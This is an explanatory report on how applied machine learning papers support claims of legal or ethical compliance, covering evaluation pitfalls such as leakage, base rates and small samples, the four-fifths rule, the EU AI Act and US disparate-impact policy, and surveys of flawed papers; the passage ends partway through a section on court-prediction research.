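# How applied machine learning papers support claims of ethical or legal compliance

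## What a compliance claim says and what evidence it needs

Applied machine learning uses models that learn patterns from examples to do practical work, such as reading medical scans, sorting job applications or picking out vehicles in drone footage. A typical paper describes a system, tests it on a set of cases and reports a score, often the share of cases the system got right. Some authors also make a compliance claim, which is a statement that the system is ethical or lawful, or that it complies with a named rule such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. Buyers, funders and officials may treat this claim as a reason to use the system, so the evidence for it matters.

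Compliance claims vary in how much they assert. A *design claim* is that the system was designed with the rule in mind. A *score claim* is that the system scores well on a measure related to the rule. A *full claim* is that the system meets the rule.

A design claim needs a list of the rule's requirements and an explanation of how the system meets each one. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) gives a careful example. Computer scientists, lawyers and staff of the Spanish job platform InfoJobs built a method for checking a deployed hiring system for bias. Such checks need facts like candidates' ethnicity or health, which the GDPR bars companies from processing unless an exception applies. The team used multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique that lets several parties calculate a joint result without seeing one another's data. Candidates give their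 consent to an independent third party, and only after learning the outcome of their application, because people who want a job are not really free to refuse a prospective employer. The paper calls the protocol "legally compliant" and supports this with legal reasoning and an industrial trial on a real platform, but not with a ruling by a court or regulator.

A score claim needs the measurement, a description of the cases behind it, and some reason to think that the measure tracks what the rule protects. A full claim needs all of that and must also address every legal element of the rule, including any that no measurement covers. It must also be specific about what compliance means. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) lists the decisions facing anyone who wants a system to follow the law: which country's law, which areas of it, which method of interpretation,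 and whether the assurance is a probability or a formal guarantee. It also describes how to test legal compliance in real settings as an open question for its field. When a paper makes a full claim but gives only the evidence for a score claim, the evidence does not support the claim.

### The chain from rule to conclusion

Researchers take several steps to get from a *rule* to the claim "our system complies". The rule protects or forbids something, which is the *target*. The target is seldom recorded, so researchers choose a recorded quantity, the *proxy*, to stand in for it. They take the proxy's values from a *data set*, calculate a *score*, and draw a *conclusion*.

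An imaginary paper tests a tool that shortlists job applicants in the EU. The rule is the ban on indirect sex discrimination, and the target is unjustified disadvantage to women. The proxy is the gap between the rates at which the tool shortlists men and women, and the data set is 5,000 old applications to a logistics firm. The score is 97%, meaning that women are shortlisted at 97% of the men's rate. The authors conclude that the tool complies with EU equality law. Any one of these steps can fail even if the others are sound.

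A paper may cite the wrong country's rule, or an old version of the right one. In arguing that their protocol was needed, He and colleagues relied on the EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, when it let developers use sensitive data for bias checks only before a system reached the market. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July regulation amending the Act, extended that permission to deployers, the organisations that use a system. The protocol may be as sound as before, but part of the legal case for needing it has changed.

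A paper can also quote the right rule but misstate what it prohibits, for instance by treating every gap between groups as unlawful, when legality also depends on whether the employer can justify the gap.

The proxy can also fail, because shortlisting rates may match even when the women are at the bottom of the list, where recruiters never look. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a subtler case, in which a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the totals are equal even though the model treats the groups differently.

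A data set can be accurate but come from the wrong setting. For example, a hospital can learn little about its own applicants from data on applicants to a logistics firm.

Authors may calculate the score on the same applications the tool learned from, or on too few people. If ten applicants are over sixty and the tool shortlists four, shortlisting one more raises the rate from 40% to 50%. Ferrara warns that comparing a single number with a fixed threshold produces false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones.

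If all of that is in order, the authors have shown that the tool shortlisted men and women at similar rates in this sample. The claim "complies with EU equality law" also covers age, religion and disability, which they did not measure. Stronger evidence for one part of the argument also does not strengthen the others. For example, a data set ten times the size gives a steadier score but does not change how good the proxy is.

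### Three rules and what they ask

The law of war's rule of distinction requires those who plan or carry out an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A school can therefore become a military objective when troops move in and stop being one when they leave, with no change in how the building looks. Civilians lose protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and in case of doubt the attacker must presume that a person is a civilian. The rule depends on use, timing and what the attacker could know, but a model that labels buildings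 or vehicles in images measures only their appearance.

Indirect discrimination is the EU's term for a practice that looks neutral but puts people with a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, at a particular disadvantage. The practice may still be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. The closest US doctrine is disparate impact, which covers practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, even without proof of intent. An employer can defend such a practice as job-related and necessary to the business, and the complainant can reply that a less discriminatory alternative was available. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but it did not change the statute. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*,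 examined 15 US enforcement actions over algorithms and found that machine learning research fits them poorly. Researchers often equate disparate impact with unequal outcomes, which leaves out the employer's defence and the search for an alternative. They also rely on the four-fifths rule, a comparison of selection rates that the responsible agency calls "merely a rule of thumb".

The GDPR covers only personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, so anonymous data fall outside it. Whether data are anonymous depends on all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Deleting names is rarely enough, since a birth date, a postcode and a rare diagnosis may together point to one patient. Synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) must meet the same standard. The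 European Data Protection Board, the body of national regulators, advised authorities in December 2024 to judge case by case whether an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous.

Courts and regulators apply all three rules to the facts of each case. A score can be good evidence on some of those facts. A gap in selection rates helps show whether a group was disadvantaged, and the success rate of an attempt to re-identify patients helps show whether they are identifiable. But it takes judgment to decide whether the employer's aim was legitimate or whether an attacker should have waited for better information. In discrimination cases, as He and colleagues explain, a court may condemn a system that looks fair on a chosen metric and may accept one that leaves a group worse off.

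### What the EU AI Act asks about data and accuracy

The AI Act uses vocabulary closer to that of a machine learning paper than those rules do. Its main technical requirements apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, and others because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I).

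Article 10, in the European Commission's published text, requires data sets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. Developers must take account of the place and setting of use, examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and identify gaps. One clause covers the assumptions developers make about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", including their choice of proxy. A developer who uses arrests as a proxy for crimes would have to acknowledge that assumption.

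Article 15, also on the European Commission's site, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout a system's life, but sets no number. Providers must declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use, and the European Commission's *Recital 74* ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the state of the art. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, treats whether a provider has documented the error rates as a yes-or-no question, while whether the accuracy threshold suits the intended use needs an assessment in context. A paper that reports 96% accuracy gives some evidence for the first check, but none that 96% is enough for the intended use.

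As of December 2026, Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus moved their start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems that conform to those standards will be presumed to comply, but *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) lists only one as published, on quality management. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the Act does not cover research and prototyping before a system's release, or systems built exclusively for military purposes. The provider of a high-risk product has to show compliance in a formal conformity assessment before sale. Authors who wrote in 2026 that their prototype complied with Article 10 or 15 could therefore support, at most, a prediction that it would comply once the articles applied.

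### The terms behind a score

*Training data* are the examples a model learns from. *Test data* are separate examples that researchers keep back to measure how well it performs. They are kept separate because a model can memorise its training examples and then fail on new ones. Article 3 of the Act, in the European Commission's text, puts this separation into law by defining testing data as data for "an independent evaluation" before the system goes on the market. Developers often keep a third set, *validation data*, for tuning the model during development.

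*Leakage* occurs when information that would be unavailable in real use reaches the model or its test and inflates the score. If one scan of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model can succeed by recognising the patient. If the inputs to a model meant to predict a disease include the drugs prescribed for it, the model can infer the diagnosis from the prescription.

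The *base rate* is the share of cases in which the event of interest occurs. If 100,000 people pass through a railway station with a face recognition system in a day, and ten of them are on a watch list, the base rate is one in 10,000. Researchers often test systems on data in which the event is far more common, because rare cases are hard to collect.

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system catches. If it catches nine of ten true cases, its sensitivity is 90%.

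*Specificity* is the share of non-cases that a system correctly passes over. If 100,000 people who are not on any list walk through the station, a system with 99.9% specificity will still stop about 100 of them. The Commission's *Scope and objectives* also says that an error rate of 0.1% can have a significant impact at train stations.

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct. Here nine of about 109 alarms are correct, a precision of roughly 8%. On a test set of 1,000 listed and 1,000 unlisted people, the same system would raise 900 correct alarms and one false one. Its precision would rise to 99.9% only because the base rate, the share of listed people among those checked, is higher.

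### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody appears to have counted compliance claims across medicine, hiring, law, data protection and defence, so it is unknown how common they are or how many go beyond their evidence. The closest cross-field count is *Governance by Evidence* (Veskoukis and Kalles, 2025), which covers where researchers handle legally sensitive data but not what they say about the law. It collected 4,686 papers from 12 sectors on decision trees, models that reach an answer through a series of simple conditions, and used a language model with human spot checks to identify which inputs fall under EU or US privacy law. Only 596 of the abstracts clearly named an input. Health data was the largest regulated category.

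*On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (2026) examines compliance more directly but covers only one field. It rates 35 papers on language models in transport against technical duties in the AI Act and reports "near-absent real security compliance". However, a system can lack a safeguard without its paper falsely claiming one, and most research prototypes are not subject to these duties.

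The remaining evidence must come from narrower studies. Surveys of papers show how common a flaw is within one field, and re-analyses show how much correcting the flaw changes a published result. Attack experiments and simulations test whether a claimed property holds, while records of systems in use show what happened to real people. Some failures can be shown without data because they follow from the arithmetic of the scores.

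## Why a system can score well and still break the rule

### Testing on data the model has already seen

The simplest way to get a misleading score is to test a model on its own training data. Suppose a researcher labels each of 1,000 job applications "suitable" or "unsuitable" by tossing a coin, then trains a nearest-neighbour model on them. This kind of model classifies an application by finding the most similar one in its training data and copying its label. If the researcher tests the model on the same 1,000 applications, the most similar application is always the application itself, so the model scores 100%, as long as no two identical applications have different labels. On new applications labelled the same way, it would be right half the time.

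The model would also look perfectly fair on the same test. It makes no errors for men or women, so any measure that compares their error rates would show no gap.

Most researchers know to keep test data separate, but they can easily overlook an earlier step that used the test data. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give the standard example in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009). It uses cross-validation, in which researchers divide their data into several parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until they have tested on every part. The example has 50 cases, split evenly between two classes, and 5,000 random features unrelated to the classes, so every model has a true error rate of 50%. The researcher picks the 100 features that correlate most strongly with the class labels across all 50 cases before cross-validating a nearest-neighbour model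 that uses them. Over 50 simulations, the average measured error was 3%.

The result is due to luck. With 50 cases, the correlation between a random feature and the labels is usually within about 0.14 of zero. But the researcher chooses from 5,000 features, and the top 100 all have correlations of roughly 0.3 or more. Because the researcher used all 50 cases to choose them, these features also match the labels of the cases that cross-validation later holds out. Choosing the features again in each round, using only that round's training cases, returns the measured error to about 50%.

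Other steps can leak information in the same way. If a team tries 20 models with no skill on the same 100 test cases, half of them positive, the best will score about 59% on average, and reporting only that score will make the model look better than chance. Copying rare cases to balance a data set before splitting it can also leak information, since copies of the same case can end up in both the training and test sets.

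### When the rule protects a rare case

Even on fresh test data, a system can have high overall accuracy while failing in the cases that the rule is about. For example, a military system might review 10,000 scenes, 100 of which contain one person whom the law protects from attack. If it always answers "none", it misses all 100 protected people but is still 99% accurate, because it is right about the other 9,900 scenes.

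A detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% finds 80 of the 100 people and raises a false alarm in 198 of the other 9,900 scenes. The table compares this detector with the program that always answers "none", and also includes a test in which half of the scenes contain a protected person.

| | Always "none", realistic test | Detector, realistic test | Detector, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
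| Scenes with a protected person | 100 | 100 | 5,000 |
| People found | 0 | 80 | 4,000 |
| People missed | 100 | 20 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | 0 | 198 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 97.8% | 89% |
| Precision | no alarms | 28.8% | 97.6% |

On the realistic test, the detector is less accurate than a program that never raises an alarm. Accuracy counts a missed person and a false alarm as equally bad, so each correct alarm gains the detector one scene over that program and each false alarm loses it one. The detector can therefore be more accurate only if more than half of its alarms are correct. The two errors are not equally bad under the law of war, because of its presumption of civilian status.

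Precision has a different weakness. As in the railway station example, it depends on the base rate:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The same detector has a precision of 97.6% when half of the scenes contain a protected person, 28.8% when one in 100 does, and 3.8% when one in 1,000 does. If a paper reports only the balanced test, a buyer could expect nearly every alarm to be correct, but about seven in ten would be false if one scene in 100 contained a protected person.

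Most detectors give each scene a number and raise an alarm if the number passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more people but causes more false alarms. Researchers usually draw this trade-off as one of two curves. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate, which is the share of empty scenes that trigger an alarm. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, another name for sensitivity. In the example, the detector has the same point on the ROC curve in both tests, at 80% sensitivity and a 2% false alarm rate. On the precision-recall curve, its precision falls from 97.6% in the balanced test to 28.8% in the realistic one.

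Researchers disagree about which curve to use for rare events. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot When Evaluating Binary Classifiers on Imbalanced Datasets* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues for the precision-recall curve because a ROC curve can look excellent while most alarms are false. If the detector's specificity rose from 98% to 99%, its point on the ROC chart would move by only 1% of the chart's width, but false alarms would halve and precision would rise from 28.8% to 44.7%.

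*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replied that the area under the precision-recall curve, a common one-number summary of performance, is not generally better for rare events. It gives more weight to mistakes among the cases a model scores highest, so it can favour improvements for groups where the event is more common. This is a serious drawback if the rule requires equal treatment.

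The argument over which curve to use is mostly about how to rank models. For a compliance claim, the choice of curve matters less than whether the paper reports sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the system will use, along with the base rate where it will be deployed. Readers can calculate precision from those three numbers, but not from the area under either curve, which averages over thresholds that nobody will use.

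### Too few cases to show that misses are rare

Suppose the detector's developers improve it and test it on 20 new scenes that each contain a protected person, and it finds all 20. This doesn't show that the detector never misses, because one that misses 5% of protected people would also find all 20 in about 36% of such tests (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

Statisticians usually calculate the highest miss rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of 20 finds in a row is (1 − p)^20. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of about 14%, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound. The test therefore rules out miss rates above 14% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

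To show a miss rate below 1% by the same standard, the developers need 299 scenes with a protected person and no misses, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. If the detector misses one, they need 473. If one ordinary scene in 100 includes a protected person, they would have to collect about 29,900 scenes to get 299 that do. They can search for such scenes instead, but the scenes still have to be independent and resemble those in actual use. Three hundred frames from ten videos are closer to ten independent cases than to 300. And if nearly all the people in the scenes are adults, the test gives little evidence about children.

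A large data set can make this problem harder to see. In the 10,000-scene test, the 95% margin of error on overall accuracy is about 0.3 percentage points. But the 80% sensitivity is estimated from 100 people, and its 95% interval runs from about 71% to 87%.

Comparisons between groups need even more data. If a medical model catches 40 of 50 true cases among women and 40 of 50 among men, the measured gap is zero, but the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, so the model could be much worse for one sex. Researchers would need roughly 3,000 true cases of each sex to bring the margin down to two points. A paper that found "no significant difference" in a small sample has not shown that the groups fare equally.

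Small samples also make it hard to tell which group is worst off. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated fairness audits of models that predict facts such as income from US census survey data. Tomar left out groups with fewer than 25 people in the test data. Even so, about 58% of the time, changing only an audit's random seed, and with it the sample, changed which combination of race and sex had the lowest accuracy.

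### When the record misses more of one group

The calculations so far assume that the labels are correct. In many fields, the labels come from records made for another purpose, and those records may be less complete for some groups than for others.

Suppose hospital records show an illness for 90% of the people in group A who have it, but only 60% of those in group B, perhaps because people in group B see doctors less often. Suppose also that nobody has a false diagnosis. A developer trains a model that predicts without error who has the diagnosis on record.

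| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who are ill | 200 | 300 |
| People with a recorded diagnosis, all flagged by the model | 180 | 180 |
| Cases missed, judged by the record | 0 | 0 |
| Cases missed in fact | 20 (10%) | 120 (40%) |

Measured against the record, the model has 100% accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision in both groups. It also flags 18% of each group, so their selection rates are equal. Yet ill people in group B are four times as likely to be missed as those in group A.

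If the two groups were equally ill, with 200 cases each, the model would flag 180 people in group A and 120 in group B. The selection rates would now differ, but so would the recorded rates of illness, so the developer could conclude that group B is healthier and that the model is right to flag fewer of its members. A US algorithm that predicted the cost of care instead of the need for it had a related fault.

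A theorem about fairness measures shows how completely a proxy can hide the problem. Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Incompatibility*, restate it from earlier work by Kleinberg and colleagues. It concerns models that give each person a score between 0 and 1, and three things that people might want from such scores:

- the average score in each group equals the share of true cases in that group (calibration);
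- people who are true cases get the same average score in every group;
- people who are not true cases get the same average score in every group.

Let b be a group's base rate, y the average score of its true cases and x the average score of everyone else. Calibration requires that x(1 − b) + yb = b. If two groups have the same x and y but different base rates, the equation must hold for two values of b, which is possible only if x is 0 and y is 1. So when base rates differ, only a perfect model can meet all three conditions.

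When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot have both the same error rates and the same share of correct alarms in each group. For example, if a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups with base rates of 20% and 40%, its alarms are correct 67% of the time in the first group and 84% in the second. Zehlike and colleagues point out that the law generally bans discrimination without giving priority to any one measure, so authors who report a single measure need to defend that choice.

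The model in the illness example meets all three conditions because it predicts the record perfectly, but it fails two of them when judged against who is actually ill. The average score of people who are ill is 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B, and each group's overall average score is below its true rate of illness. Zehlike and colleagues accept a warning from earlier legal research that measures based on skewed labels can perpetuate bias, so they limit the use of their own method.

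A larger set of records would have the same gaps, so the developer needs a separate measurement of the target. Doctors could examine 300 randomly chosen people from each group, whether or not they had a diagnosis. The doctors should find about six unrecorded cases in group A and 36 in group B, which is enough to expose the problem.

### The four-fifths rule

Researchers can mistake a familiar proxy for the law. One example is the four-fifths rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. To apply it, an employer divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a company hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.7. Under the guidelines (EEOC, 1978), federal agencies "generally" regard a ratio below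 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (the guidelines' term for disparate impact) and generally do not regard a higher ratio as such evidence.

The same paragraph contains exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a recruitment drive drew an unusual pool of applicants. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but not age or disability. The employer can still show that the procedure is job-related.

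Feldman and colleagues turned the rule into a formula in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015). Under their definition, a data set has disparate impact if one group's rate of favourable outcomes is at most 80% of the majority group's. Watkins, McKenna and Chen described what the formula leaves out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022). The rule is guidance on what some agencies will usually treat as evidence, but the formula turns it into a definition. The formula is also not limited to employment, or to race, sex and ethnic group, and it compares a group's rate with that of the largest group instead of the group with the highest rate.

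Fairness toolkits, software packages for testing models for bias, then spread the formula. Watkins and colleagues looked at seven in February 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. One of them, Audit-AI, described it as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Another, Aequitas, also applied the threshold to measures such as false positive rates and gave models within the limits a "pass". Microsoft's Fairlearn, the most downloaded of the seven, suggested no threshold. But Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for one in Fairlearn and then took 80% from IBM's toolkit instead.

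Simple cases show how the ratio can mislead:

- **Small numbers.** A company selects men at a rate of 50% and decides on each of ten women by tossing a coin. It will choose three or fewer women about 17% of the time, and the ratio will then be 0.6 or lower, even though the procedure is fair.
- **Large numbers.** A company selects 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.84, which passes, but 800 fewer women get through, and chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap that size.
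- **Choice of outcome.** A screening test passes 98% of men and 90% of women, for a ratio of 0.92. The same test rejects women at five times the rate of men.
- **Choice of comparison group.** Three ethnic groups have selection rates of 40%, 60% and 36%, and the first is the largest. The 1978 rule compares the third group with the second and gets 0.6. The 2015 formula compares it with the first and gets 0.9.
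- **Several stages.** An automated screen passes 60% of men and 30% of women, and interviewers then choose 30% of the remaining men and 60% of the remaining women. Overall, 18% of each sex get the job. The guidelines say that agencies will not usually pursue a single stage in such a case, but the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that people rejected at one stage can still sue.

An employer can also improve the ratio without helping anyone. A company that hires 50% of men and 35% of women can raise its ratio from 0.70 to 0.81 by hiring only 43% of men. Tomar found a similar effect with a method that sets separate thresholds for each group to equalise error rates. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both for the population as a whole and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. Few of those models would have passed the audit's own limit on lost accuracy, so the finding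 is more a warning against looking only at the gap between groups than a forecast of what auditors would recommend.

Equal selection rates also don't rule out intentional discrimination. A company could choose the best-qualified men and pick women at random at the same rate. In a related case, parents in Maryland allege that a school admissions policy was designed to disadvantage Asian American children. According to *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026), the case was originally dismissed because those children were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. The Supreme Court agreed in October to decide whether a group in that position has to show disproportionate harm.

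### The case for keeping the rule as a screen

The ratio is still useful. Employers can calculate it from records the guidelines already tell them to keep, and it helps an agency with limited staff decide which of thousands of employers to look at first. Some errors are acceptable in an initial screen if a fuller investigation follows.

The ratio of selection rates also makes up for a weakness of significance tests, which courts tend to prefer. With a million applicants of each sex, a difference between selection rates of 50% and 49.8% is statistically significant, although few people would consider it important. The ratio is 0.996, which shows how small the gap is. A careful paper would report both the ratio, which measures the size of a gap, and a significance test, which checks whether chance could explain it.

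The law firm Ogletree describes this sort of analysis as a statistical method for measuring whether outcomes differ across groups, not as a legal theory. On that view, an employer has reason to measure the gap whatever the current law on disparate impact, because the data can also help prove intentional discrimination.

These are good reasons to calculate the ratio and to investigate when it is low, but they do not support a claim that a system with a ratio of 0.85 complies with the law. The defence of the ratio depends on someone examining the system more closely afterwards, and a toolkit that prints "pass" gives users a reason to skip that examination.

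### Current US federal policy

The federal government has moved sharply away from disparate impact since the executive order of April 2025. The EEOC decided to stop investigations based on it, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up such cases, Law360 reports in *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office argues that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal outcomes alone and so push them to make decisions based on race. It reads Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, as forbidding only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional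 discrimination". Under that reading, selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related, and workers have to prove both that a specific practice caused the gap in outcomes and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it.

The opinion did not repeal the guidelines, which it noted were still in effect. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the EEOC had since asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and let other agencies keep using the guidelines. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

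Disparate impact remains part of Title VII because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. Workers can still sue, and the Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts. The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) also tells employers that liability will not disappear with the guidelines.

The change matters for papers that cite the four-fifths rule as "US law", because the rule was never the legal test and soon may not even be EEOC guidance. Developers who adjust a model until it passes also run a legal risk. The 1991 amendments forbid employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests for different races or sexes, which is close to what some bias-reduction methods do. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact suit.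 The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have lost that suit.

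## Surveys of published papers

The arithmetic of scores shows which errors are possible, and reviewers survey published papers to find out how often they occur. They collect papers from a field, define an error and read each paper for signs of it. Their count means little unless they report which papers they chose and how they defined the error, because it depends on both.

### Eight types of leakage

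In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered reviews from many fields and sorted the leakage those reviews described into eight types, grouped into three categories.

| Head | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data are not kept apart | No test set | A team scores a model on the cases it learned from. |
| | Joint preprocessing | A team fills gaps in the records with averages that include the test cases. |
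| | Joint feature selection | A team picks the most useful features with the test cases included. |
| | Duplicates | Two merged collections contain the same X-ray, and one copy lands in each set. |
| The model uses illegitimate features | Illegitimate features | A model predicts high blood pressure from prescriptions for blood pressure drugs. |
| The test cases differ from those in the claim | Temporal leakage | A model trained on judgments from 2020 "forecasts" judgments from 2015. |
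| | Dependent cases | Tissue samples from one patient are in both sets. |
| | Sampling bias | A test of an autism model leaves out borderline cases. |

Having no test set is the crudest of these errors, but it was still common in the late 2010s. Poldrack and colleagues reviewed 100 neuropsychiatry studies from 2017 and 2018 that claimed to predict patients' outcomes. In 45 of them, the only evidence was the model's fit to its training data, according to a summary in *REFORMS*, a set of recommendations for machine-learning-based science.

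Illegitimate features are harder to identify because a feature can be legitimate in one model and a leak in another. The same prescriptions would be legitimate in a model that predicts side effects. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask researchers to justify each feature using knowledge of the field.

The last category, sampling bias, falls outside many definitions of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not count it, but they include it because it inflates scores in the same way. A reviewer with a narrower definition would find fewer affected papers. But sampling bias matters a great deal for compliance claims. For example, if a test of a military detector left out everyone whose status was unclear, it would omit the people whom the law presumes to be civilians.

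### A running total of 648 papers

The 2023 article drew on 22 reviews in 17 fields, which found leakage in 294 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan continued the list on a website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. As of its last update in May 2024, the list included 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers, 156 of which came from one survey of court prediction.

The total is not a rate, because 21 of the 41 entries lack a count of the papers examined. Seven entries are criticisms of a single paper. The other 20 entries cover 1,014 papers, of which 560 (55%) had leakage. That share depends heavily on which fields are in the list, and it falls to 48% without the court prediction survey. Among individual reviews, it ranges from 18 of 122 papers in one on neuroimaging to 17 of 17 in one on satellite images.

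Kapoor and Narayanan describe their count of affected papers as a lower bound. They could not search for reviews systematically because fields use different names for the same mistakes. Many affected papers must also be missing, since most reviewers read only the papers and not the code. The list includes only reviews that found errors, so a review that checked 50 papers and found nothing wrong would not change the total.

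Counting papers with data leakage also gives every leak the same weight. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports experiments on 2,047 data sets in which selection leakage inflated scores the most and estimation leakage the least. A field with many small leaks could therefore have more trustworthy scores than a field with a few large ones.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys still find leakage in most papers in some fields. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) examined security research that relies on large language models, using the 72 papers from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024 that met their criteria. Two reviewers judged each paper separately against written guidelines and then resolved their disagreements.

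The survey covered nine problems, and every paper had at least one. Leakage was present in 15 papers, partly present in five and likely in 27, a total of 47 (65%). "Likely" includes cases where the test data was online before the model's developer stopped collecting training data. The model may have learned the answers, but outsiders can't check without access to the training data. Without the likely cases, the share falls to 28%. Only ten of the 47 papers discussed the leakage problem.

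To see how much such leakage matters, Evertz and colleagues added 20% of the test data to a model's training data. This raised the model's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, by about 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The most common problem, found throughout 53 of the 72 papers, was that authors did not say exactly which model they had used. Evertz and colleagues ran a published method for detecting hate speech on three versions of GPT-4, a model that OpenAI has since replaced. The method caught between 41% and 82% of hateful posts, depending on the version. If a paper says only that "GPT-4" meets a content rule, a reader can't tell which version the claim is about.

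In medicine, *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (Racz and Csukly, 2026) examines 95 papers drawn from recent review articles. The papers used EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to tell people with schizophrenia from healthy people. Racz and Csukly looked for two faults and, by their count, 61 of the papers had at least one. In 41 papers, researchers cut each recording into short segments and let segments from the same person into both the training and test data. In 34, they chose their features before separating the two sets. Fourteen papers had both faults.

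The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% in papers with leakage and 86% in papers without it, but these papers may also differ in other ways. Six papers allow a better comparison because they split the same data both ways. Their average accuracy fell from 99% to 88% when they kept each person's segments together. Racz and Csukly then ran their own models on three public data sets. In the smallest, with 28 people, one model's accuracy dropped from 97% to 65%. Half of those people were healthy, so guessing would have been 50% accurate.

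Reviewers can also check whether a paper's numbers are possible. If a single test includes 50 patients with a disease, the sensitivity must be a multiple of 2%, so a reported sensitivity of 91% is wrong. Fazekas and Kovács checked the consistency of scores in 100 highly cited papers on medical image processing and found problems in about 30, according to *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026). This check doesn't require code or data, but it does not catch leakage, which inflates scores without making them inconsistent.

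### Papers that claim to predict court decisions

The largest survey in the running list is Medvedeva and McBride's *Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023). They found 171 English-language papers, published between 2014 and August 2023, that claimed to predict court decisions. Of these, 78 covered Chinese courts and at least 27 covered the European Court of Human Rights. Some papers reported very high scores, including 99% accuracy for French courts and 98% for the European Court of Human Rights.

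Medvedeva and McBride counted a paper as predicting decisions only if it tested its model on information that someone could have had before the judgment. They applied this rule to each paper's description of its data. Only 12 of the 171 papers (7%) met it. Another 156 did not, and Medvedeva and McBride could not assess the remaining three because their data were private.

Most of the papers that failed used the "facts" section of published judgments. A researcher typically separates the facts from the verdict, gives the facts to the model and asks it for the verdict. But a judge writes the facts section after the hearing, so it reflects the litigation as well as what happened. By then, each side has revised its account to answer the other, and witnesses may have departed from their earlier statements. The court has decided whom to believe where the accounts conflict, chosen which legal rules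 matter, and left out facts that have no bearing on those rules.

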